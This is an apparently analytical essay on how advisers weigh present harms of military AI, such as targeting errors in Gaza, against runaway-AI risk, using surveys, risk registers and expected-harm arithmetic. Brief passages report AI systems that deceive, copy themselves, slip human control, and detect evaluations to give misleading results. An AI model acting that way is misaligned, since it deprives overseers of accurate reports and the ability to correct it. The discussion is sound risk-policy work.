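Debates about AI often cover weapons and superintelligence together, perhaps because both bring mass death to mind. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), a review of how researchers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term", lists autonomous weapons among the usual near-term examples, along with data privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. For critics who put present harms first, military AI is also one of those harms, and may be the worst of them.

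Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In 2026 the institute and Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, published a report on military AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! broadcast about the report, Khlaaf described how armies link several flawed algorithms, so the errors of one feed into the next. Officers then miss the mistakes because of automation bias.

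Khlaaf and a colleague, Sarah Myers West, had already described such a chain in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, the Israeli army has used general-purpose AI to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic conversations, although these models make more mistakes in Arabic than in English. The results may feed into other systems that recommend targets. Another algorithm used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were nearby, a method that misses children without phones and anyone whose battery is dead. For illustration, if three steps were each right nine times in ten and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 73 times in 100.

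The evidence is weaker for military AI than for hiring software. Journalists have established a lot about which systems the Israeli army used, but armies rarely release the records that would show how many people died because of a software error, or how many would have died if officers had chosen targets without AI. The claim that evidence on present harms is firm is therefore weakest for military AI, even though it kills more people than the other present harms.

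The critics' position also conflicts with the UN's division between civilian and military AI, because an adviser whose first concern is the victims has no reason to study only one kind.

### How safe is safe enough?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) goes further, arguing that fear of an arms race and of extinction has helped AI developers replace established safety standards with weaker ones of their own, which defence ministries are accepting.

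They take their model for setting standards from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the numerical study of risk. Starr wanted engineers to estimate a risk and society to decide how much of it to accept. He thought experts doing both was a sign of autocracy. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk people face from natural hazards.

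Engineers turn limits like these into requirements for particular equipment. On one common scale, a safety system at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the loosest level up to once in ten. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting.

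Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of borrowing this vocabulary and changing what it means, which they call "safety revisionism". Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, describes a target derived from a safety case, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target set beforehand. Other developers want to show that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or say what probability of one would be acceptable.

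They make a similar complaint about general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Likewise, a high score on puzzles is very weak evidence that a model can safely help an army choose targets.

Their criticism of the vocabulary is persuasive, because they can quote the companies' own documents. They have much less evidence that weaker standards have replaced stronger ones inside defence ministries. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that examined generative AI. They say it evaluated the models' capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, before a new unit for rapid experiments replaced it. They acknowledge that few details of the new unit's testing are public, so they can't show what standard it applies. They also don't name a weapon that the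 Pentagon approved after setting aside MIL-STD-882, its system safety standard. They do quote the US Navy's chief information officer advising against using commercial models in operations, which suggests that somebody was still applying the old caution.

The arms-race half of their explanation has held up well. After their paper came out, Hegseth gave an instruction to put speed ahead of alignment, which is almost exactly what they warned about.

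The argument that fear of extinction lowers safety standards is much weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Vance was dismissing worries about safety, so the quote is poor evidence that fear of extinction lowers standards. They argue that speculative talk about AI has made "safety" easy to dismiss as unserious. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it influenced Vance or anyone who buys weapons. The Israeli army had reason to want faster targeting in a war regardless of any theory of superintelligence. And the Future of Life Institute, which takes the risk of extinction very seriously, has spent years campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons.

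Khlaaf and Myers West want to preserve democratic limits that armed forces may never have applied, given Starr's observation that military organisations care more about preserving the system than about individual lives. They also state that neural networks can't solve tasks unlike those in their training data, which is far too strong for the models of 2026. Their advice to test a model under the conditions in which soldiers will use it doesn't depend on that claim.

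Their main recommendation, which also doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that governments bring together legislators, judges and civil society to decide how much risk from military AI is acceptable, including how many deaths, and whom the limits should protect. They admit this could take years or decades. An advisory body could at least start by asking a defence ministry what failure rate it currently accepts.

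### What the House of Lords expected in 2024

Critics who put present harms first can also cite *Large language models and generative AI*, a report published in February 2024 by the Communications and Digital Committee of Britain's House of Lords. For its inquiry, the committee took evidence in 2023 on the risks of large language models, while a separate Lords committee studied weapons.

The committee took its scale from the government's National Risk Register, in which a "catastrophic" event is one that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. That threshold is much lower than worldwide harm. The committee treated existential risk as a separate category.

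| Risk | Scale of harm | Judgement in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, terrorism, disinformation and synthetic child abuse images | Minor to moderate, or up to 200 deaths | The most immediate security risks over the next three years |
| Catastrophic, such as a biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure | More than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds | Not likely within three years, but possible |
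| Existential | Billions of deaths, up to human extinction | Almost certain not to happen within three years, and highly likely not to within ten |

These judgements were more confident than the evidence behind them. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell thought they couldn't make and carry out long-term plans, but he couldn't say with any certainty that fixing such shortcomings would take more than 20 years. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs for the catastrophic cases, which makes its confidence about the next ten years hard to justify. The committee called the lack of warning signs an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to work on it urgently.

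Russell also complained that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, while developers of language models can't. Khlaaf and Myers West make the same comparison. They think worries about loss of control undermine engineering discipline, but Russell, who is best known for such worries, wanted the same discipline they do.

The committee wanted the government to monitor existential risk without letting it distract from immediate risks or from the technology's opportunities. It gave the opportunities more prominence than victims of bias. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), a public summary of the findings, lists "Focus more on opportunities" first and says the government's attention has "skewed too far towards a narrow view of AI safety". The committee was also thinking of deaths in Britain, so a foreign war in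 which software helped choose the targets could kill many thousands without registering on its scale.

The three years end in February 2027, and Britain hasn't so far suffered an AI disaster that the committee would have called catastrophic. But the reasoning behind its longer forecast is now out of date. The committee cited research suggesting that AI agents couldn't yet move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. The Hugging Face breach in summer 2026 showed that they now could.

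Expert opinion has shifted as well. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reported on a survey of national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired officers. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. FLI supported the survey, and this result compares the risk with what respondents would tolerate without giving its probability. Even so, advisers shouldn't quote the Lords' ten-year forecast as if it reflected current knowledge.

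Khlaaf rejects the idea that the Hugging Face breach vindicates people who fear runaway AI. In interviews listed by the AI Now Institute, she called the story of machines going rogue a distraction and criticised AI companies for ignoring safety and security practices that other industries have long followed. She may well be right that poor practices were the cause, but if careless companies can lose control of their agents, that is a reason to take loss of control more seriously.

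### Testing whether extinction talk distracts people

The claim that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms is partly psychological, so researchers can test it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

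Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

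Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, their ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if reading about extinction had distracted people from those harms.

The one awkward result came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest study, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from no change. The published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's looks unlikely. Participants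 consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which reading a frightening article makes someone worry less about other risks. It doesn't show what years of such articles do. The rating scales are a more serious limitation, because a participant can give every risk nine out of ten, but a minister with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their earlier studies, but their article uses the ratings to test for distraction.

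In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes put the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

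Warning of extinction may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action. This suggests that the critics overestimate the power of extinction talk and that people who fear extinction would do better to campaign on present harms.

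### Money and official attention

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tested the institutional version of the claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They reconstructed it as an argument that extinction talk attracts investment in AI, gives technology executives more say over policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

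They found little support for any of these claims. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this better than fear does. Executives had plenty of influence over policy before anyone worried about superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

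Uuk works for FLI, so the paper isn't neutral, though it concedes that some trade-offs are real. Engineers who spend their time removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to reduce existential risk. The paper's larger weakness is that it relies on a few public decisions, mostly American and mostly from 2023 and 2024, which can't show how an agency divides its staff. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked one of its examples of attention to present harms, President Biden's executive order on AI.

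Similarly, the critics' evidence about money doesn't show that work on future harms took funding from work on present ones. If Open Philanthropy hadn't spent $336 million on AI safety, a foundation that fears extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead. To show diversion, critics would have to find a donor or ministry that cut its work on present harms to pay for work on future ones.

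Britain's AI Safety Institute would be a good place to check whether concern about extinction displaces work on present harms, because the government planned to give it £400 million by the end of the decade and an official told the Lords that it would also examine "societal harms". But if work on bias lost ground after the institute was renamed in 2025, its new focus on security is at least as likely a reason as concern about extinction.

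The record suggests that talk of extinction is not what keeps advisory bodies from addressing civilian deaths in AI-assisted targeting. The UN panel's remit excludes those deaths for a different reason, and the EU's expert group kept its passage on weapons while cutting most of its material on AGI.

Companies can also use the distraction argument for their own purposes. The Lords committee found it in submissions including one from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Newsom used a version of it when he vetoed the California bill. He said the bill's focus on large models overlooked risks from smaller ones, but he also worried about burdening the state's AI companies. A company that wants no new rules can point to present harms when people worry about extinction, then to the opportunities when people worry about present harms. Advisers should ask anyone who makes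 the argument which rules on present harms they support.

### Proposals for common ground

Several researchers think the two camps should stop competing. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division a mistake. They advised people who worry about the distant future to pay attention to current policy, because today's research, rules and partnerships could affect that future. People who work on present harms could in turn use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

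Present harms might also make later disasters more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. In an example from Loi and colleagues, human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and countries then can't deal with a threat to their existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They may be right, but every step is uncertain, so their criticism that longtermists are speculating could also apply to their own example.

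Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to get rid of the labels "near-term" and "long-term", or at least use them much less. They separated four things that people mix up when they use these labels: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Targeting software used today is current technology with immediate effects. But if using it got armies used to letting machines make the decisions, its effects could last for decades, and a researcher who had labeled it "near-term" might never ask about them.

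They also show how the labels cause needless arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't assume it would come soon. The two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose borrowing the methods of corporate risk managers, who routinely deal with both small, likely losses and unlikely ruin. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year and prepare for a future in which it must burn less carbon. In a tentative chart, they rate bias as extremely likely with a lower impact, and runaway AI as unlikely with a very high impact. Managers can then reduce a risk, transfer it to someone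 else, stop the activity that causes it, or knowingly accept it.

They also recommend separating the size of a risk from the politics of discussing it. Someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and still suspect that executives talk about it to avoid regulation. This advice is useful to a committee, which could hear evidence on each question separately. But the chart only records people's estimates, and comparing one corner of it with another is a harder problem.

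Some critics will refuse to take part. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who says that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Loi and colleagues think real dialogue is impossible while longtermists use calculations in which preventing extinction always outweighs other concerns. Their objection to those calculations is reasonable, but many people who worry about catastrophe, including most defence officials, have never used them.

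*Bridging the gap*, by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposes something more modest, an "incompletely theorized agreement", which is a legal term for a deal in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention bans on military uses of AI and audits of algorithms as possible subjects. A rule requiring armies to measure a targeting system's failure rate before using it could appeal both to people worried about Gaza and to people worried about AGI. A similar deal on a budget would be much harder to reach, because each side would want spending on the other's concern to be justified.

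## How advisers measure unlike risks against one another

A minister with one budget for both targeting errors and runaway AI has to compare the two risks on a common scale. Advisers can poll experts, plot each risk by its likelihood and impact, or multiply the two to get the expected harm. They can also recommend precautions against the worst outcome without estimating its probability, or name in advance the warning signs that should make a government act. The choice of method matters because it can move a risk from first place to last.

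### What 348 experts told the UN

The UN AI Advisory Body asked for a poll to inform its 2024 report. From 13 to 25 May of that year, 348 AI experts from 68 countries rated how concerned they were that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They rated each of 14 areas of harm from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("very concerned").

The table shows the share of experts who answered 4 or 5. It also compares the average ratings of experts from the UN's Western group (western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel, New Zealand and Turkey) with those of experts from elsewhere.

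| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Western average | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| States' intentional use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
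| State use that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Companies' use of AI that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
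| Unintended autonomous actions, excluding autonomous weapons | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Three quarters of these experts were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in war, while 42 per cent felt that way about systems acting on their own in ways nobody intended (26 per cent were concerned and 16 per cent very concerned). But the organisers' categories left out cases such as a drone that attacks the wrong crowd because of a software fault. Such an attack isn't an intentional use of AI, and the category for unintended actions excluded autonomous weapons.

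A bigger problem is that answers to a question about the next 18 months can't be used to rank long-term risks. Someone who saw a one in five chance of AI escaping human control in 2035 could honestly have answered "not concerned". The 18 months ended in November 2025, before the Hugging Face breach the following summer. About one in six of the respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms did expect AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

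The question was also about whether harm would get worse, so an expert who thought AI-assisted targeting was already killing many civilians, and would continue at the same rate, had no reason to choose a high number. A single rating of concern combines a harm's likelihood with its severity, so a 4 could mean either a likely minor harm or an unlikely disaster.

In 2023, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* assessed risks over an 18-month horizon. It concluded that the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, and put digital risks such as hacking first. This was a reasonable forecast, but such a short horizon strongly favours familiar dangers, since new ones take time to develop.

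In the UN poll, Western experts rated unintended autonomous action slightly lower than other experts did, at 2.95 against 3.28, which suggests that runaway AI isn't mainly a worry of rich Western countries. The gap on state use of AI in conflict was about half as wide, at 4.03 against 4.20. With about 175 people in each group, the gap on conflict could easily be chance, but the gap on autonomous action probably isn't.

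The non-Western experts also differed by region. Those from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean rated state use in conflict about 4.4, while those from Asia and the Pacific rated it 3.93, slightly below the Western average. Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas. The organisers started with people the UN already knew and then asked for referrals, particularly in regions such discussions often leave out. The resulting group was varied but was not a random sample of the world's AI experts.

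### Surveys with a longer horizon

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey whose question suits this comparison better. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause different levels of harm by late 2030. The survey ran for three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

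Assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave 21.5 per cent to "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, hack computers or spread copies of themselves. The margins of error for these two estimates overlap almost completely. They gave misalignment about 17 per cent. The wide gap between war and runaway AI in the UN poll nearly disappears in this survey. This survey's longer time horizon is probably one reason, although the experts, categories and date also differed.

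The weapons category combines autonomous weapons with malware and engineered diseases, whoever uses them, so nobody can tell how much of the 21 per cent is due to armed forces. The financial threshold is also low, since a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. They add that the estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would allow one source to put a risk at 20 per cent and another at 2 per cent.

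They also asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, and the results show why a poll about concern can mislead. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among concerns but only twentieth by severity. This may be partly because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but could name any risk as a concern.

Perceptions of risk can also change quickly. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked economic confrontation between states first both for the immediate future and for the next two years. It had risen eight places in the two-year ranking since the previous edition. An advisory body that relied on such a ranking might have to rewrite its priorities every year.

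### Expected harm, with invented numbers

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths is ten expected deaths, although the real number will probably be either zero or 100. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm and divide their effort in proportion.

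The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that faulty targeting software has a 90 per cent chance of killing 5,000 civilians in the next 18 months, and that a runaway AI system, if there ever is one, would kill a billion people.

| Invented assumptions | Targeting errors | Runaway system | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 18 months; chance of a runaway system is 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,500 expected deaths | 1,000 expected deaths | Targeting errors |
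| Next 18 months; chance is 1 in 100,000 | 4,500 expected deaths | 10,000 expected deaths | Runaway system |
| Next 20 years; chance is 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 expected deaths | 100,000 expected deaths | Runaway system |
| Next 20 years; the same budget halves targeting errors or cuts the runaway risk by a tenth | 30,000 deaths prevented | 10,000 deaths prevented | Targeting errors |

The first two rows differ only in the probability of a runaway system, and the ranking of the two risks reverses at about 4.5 in a million. Two advisers could therefore agree that a runaway system was extremely unlikely and still give the minister opposite advice, because one put the probability at one in a million and the other at one in 100,000. No evidence available today could settle which of them was right.

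In the third row, the targeting errors continue at the same rate for 20 years, while the runaway system becomes more likely as AI improves. That rising likelihood changes the order. If both risks stayed constant from year to year, a longer horizon would increase their totals in proportion and leave the order unchanged. Someone who expects AI to stay at roughly its present level should therefore put the targeting errors first, even over 20 years.

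The last row compares how much policy can reduce each risk. The runaway system still has the higher expected harm, but the money saves three times as many lives if the government spends it on targeting. An official who divided the budget in proportion to expected harm, as the standard advises, would put more of it where it saves fewer lives.

There is little evidence on how much policy can reduce these risks. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to suppose that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts. The estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks then fell by 9 points to 12 per cent, and from misalignment by 8 points to 9 per cent. These reductions are nearly equal, but the researchers described the policies only briefly, so different experts may have imagined very different ones. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms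 from AI* (2026), the RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American experts which measures would most reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, starting from the premise that nobody knew how well the various measures work.

The example doesn't use the real survey figures because the survey counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths, so nobody can convert its percentages into deaths. If the experts had all meant a million deaths, a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe from misalignment would come to 170,000 expected deaths over five years, compared with about 15,000 from the invented targeting software.

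Critics of longtermism have a point about calculations of expected harm, because an adviser who wants a risk ranked first can assume a bigger disaster without any new evidence. These calculations also weight all deaths equally, whereas many people think a government has a special duty to those its own army might kill.

Advisers can deal with some of this by reporting the probability at which their recommendation would change, instead of one best estimate. For example, they could tell a minister that the runaway system should come first if its chance is above 4.5 in a million. The minister would then know that the disagreement is about whether the chance is above that figure.

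### What a risk matrix hides

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. A good example is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, which is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the grid has five bands of likelihood and five of impact. The lowest likelihood band is anything below 0.2 per cent, and the highest impact band is "catastrophic".

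Every probability that the example gives the runaway system falls in the lowest likelihood band. The system would sit in the same square of the grid whether its chance was one in a million or one in 10,000, although the expected deaths differ a hundredfold. A chance just under 0.2 per cent, which would mean almost two million expected deaths, would also belong there. The targeting errors, at 90 per cent, would go in the highest band. If the victims were in Britain, the 5,000 deaths would also count as catastrophic, since the scale that the House of Lords committee borrowed from an earlier register applies that label to more than 1,000 deaths. The targeting errors would then rank above the runaway system on the grid under every assumption in the table.

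The register also uses two time horizons. Officials assess malicious risks over two years, because these can change quickly, and other risks over five. A danger with a 0.09 per cent chance of happening in any year has about a 0.18 per cent chance over two years, which is in the lowest band, and about a 0.45 per cent chance over five, which is in the next band up. Officials could therefore rate the same AI-assisted disaster as less likely if terrorists caused it than if it were an accident.

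Officials describe each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and leave out highly unlikely extremes. This is meant to avoid comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to a document on the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). That rule is fair, and advisers on AI often break it by comparing a typical drone error with human extinction. But leaving out unlikely extremes could also exclude the billion-death case before anyone compared it with other risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each government department assesses the risks it is responsible for, and panels of experts from inside and outside government then challenge the results.

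These choices make more sense for emergency planners, who are the register's main readers. The UK Government lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios in the register, and prepares for consequences that many of them share, such as power cuts or overcrowded hospitals. A local council can stock generators but can't do much about an event that kills a billion people, so it loses little if the grid treats all tiny probabilities alike. Treating them alike becomes a problem when someone uses the grid to decide which disasters a country should try to prevent.

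AI has no square of its own on the UK government's risk grid, although a nuclear miscalculation between other countries does. The government counts AI among "chronic" risks, which slowly erode security, the economy or people's way of life, but officials also consider how AI might worsen sudden events such as cyberattacks. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) says that assessing risks by probability works less well for long-running problems, so officials used workshops and future scenarios to assess 26 of them. Its entry on AI covers bias, fraud, job losses and a possible arms race between countries, but not loss of control.

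Loss of control may be an acute risk rather than a chronic one. The government defines an acute risk as a distinct, time-limited event that requires an emergency response. The Hugging Face breach fits that definition better than it fits the definition of a chronic risk, which describes slow erosion.

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science ministry keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes these scenarios and covers defence, national security, the economy and society. British officials therefore have military AI and loss of control on the same list, as supporters of a joint process would want. Jarvis didn't say how officials rank the entries.

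Other officials avoid probabilities too. The House of Lords Library notes that it is uncertain how likely or harmful loss of control might be. It quotes Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, who raised the possibility in October 2025 but said he wasn't "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives policymakers several possible futures, built from six major uncertainties. Such scenarios let a minister test a plan against an unlikely future without first agreeing how unlikely it is, but they don't help much with deciding how to divide a budget.

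### RAND's six hazards

The US government has tried comparing only the very largest risks. In 2022 Congress required the homeland security and emergency management authorities to assess threats to human civilisation, and they asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs, to help. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

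Every hazard on the list could set back civilisation worldwide, so advisers don't have to weigh thousands of likely deaths against a billion unlikely ones. But the list omits ordinary targeting errors and biased hiring tools, so a minister can't use it to decide how much to spend on them. It also has separate entries for AI and nuclear war, so a war that AI helps to start has no obvious place.

RAND reported that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, while the danger from volcanoes and asteroids should stay constant. Advisers can often judge a trend when they can't judge a probability. Geologists and astronomers can count craters and old eruptions, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes. People can still see that AI systems are becoming more capable and that more organisations depend on them. However, a rising risk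 may still be much smaller than a constant one.

Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the assessment's researchers, told a RAND event in 2024 that he worried about AI harms that build up gradually, and compared AI to climate change as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe". If he's right, the present harms that the assessment leaves out could be the early stages of the AI catastrophe it considers.

### Asking who is vulnerable

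The UN AI Advisory Body didn't think ranking risks was enough. Its members called a complete, permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and suggested starting from the people AI could harm. Advisers would ask who is at risk, where they are and who should be accountable. The members sorted vulnerabilities under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

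This method brings civilian victims of war back into the discussion. It classifies AI-assisted targeting, manipulation and discrimination as threats to individual dignity, and lethal autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as threats to physical safety.

The method can also lead quite directly to policies. The members considered children, who produce, by their account, a third of the world's data and will live with AI's effects for longest. They recommended that developers assess how a system would affect children before releasing it, and that designers consult children. When the pollsters asked the 348 experts whom they feared for, the most prominent answers included marginalised communities, the global South, children and women. Some experts named people in armed conflict.

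The method works less well for a danger to everybody. None of the four headings covers humanity as a whole, and if a runaway system could kill everyone, asking who is vulnerable doesn't single out any group. A few respondents did answer "everyone". The method also doesn't show how much to spend on each group. It's probably most useful as a check on an expected-harm calculation, because it would quickly reveal whether the calculation counted only deaths in the adviser's own country.

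Saeri and colleagues combined the two approaches by asking the experts about vulnerability and responsibility as well as severity. The experts thought the general public and people who use AI were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They considered companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. These answers are a good reason not to leave the weighing of risks to the industry, since the companies best placed to prevent a disaster may not suffer most from it.

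### Acting before the proof arrives

All these methods work better with good evidence, which often comes late. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice this creates. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted the same phrase and warned that, by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it.

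A government could reduce the uncertainty about AI-assisted targeting within months by letting independent advisers read the records that armies rarely release. No such records exist for a severe loss of control over AI. Demanding more evidence is therefore a poor overall policy for loss of control, but a reasonable first step on targeting, even though people may die during the review.

Precaution is one way to act without proof. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty shouldn't delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. An adviser who applies this principle to AI can justify some protection with a credible argument that a catastrophe could happen and that nobody could undo it, without showing that it is probable.

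Precaution works well when one option is clearly safer, but people disagree about which option is safer for military AI. An adviser who fears runaway systems will want to slow down, while a defence adviser who fears a Chinese lead will want to speed up, and both can call their advice precautionary. Limiting precaution to "cost-effective" measures also brings back the problem it was meant to avoid, because nobody can tell whether a measure is worth its cost without some idea of how likely the danger is. Precaution is easiest to defend for cheap, reversible measures, such as compulsory incident reporting or a tested way to switch a system off.

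Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Yoshua Bengio, said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high" (UN News, 2026). She was judging how much risk people should accept as well as estimating how much there is. Someone could accept her estimate and still think the benefits justify the risks.

Governments or companies can also address the dilemma with preset thresholds, agreeing now to take a certain step if a certain thing happens. The UN Advisory Body did this very loosely when it named the developments that might justify an international AI agency. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree on what would change their minds. They're also more likely to be honest about it before a profitable product or a military advantage depends on the answer.

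The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves. A statement on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried by the news agency AAP, welcomed such "if-then" commitments but noted that risk managers still have few quantitative benchmarks to base them on.

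Thresholds are much easier to set for targeting software than for runaway AI. An army could promise to suspend a targeting system if more than one in 100 of its recommended targets turned out to be civilians, and inspectors could check the strikes afterwards. Runaway AI has to be tested for before it causes harm, and the UN panel warns that leading models are getting better at detecting tests and producing misleading results. A model might therefore pass the threshold without its evaluators noticing. Advisers who recommend a threshold for such models should set it well below the level of ability they consider dangerous, and name the official who can stop the work when a model reaches it.

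## Whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe

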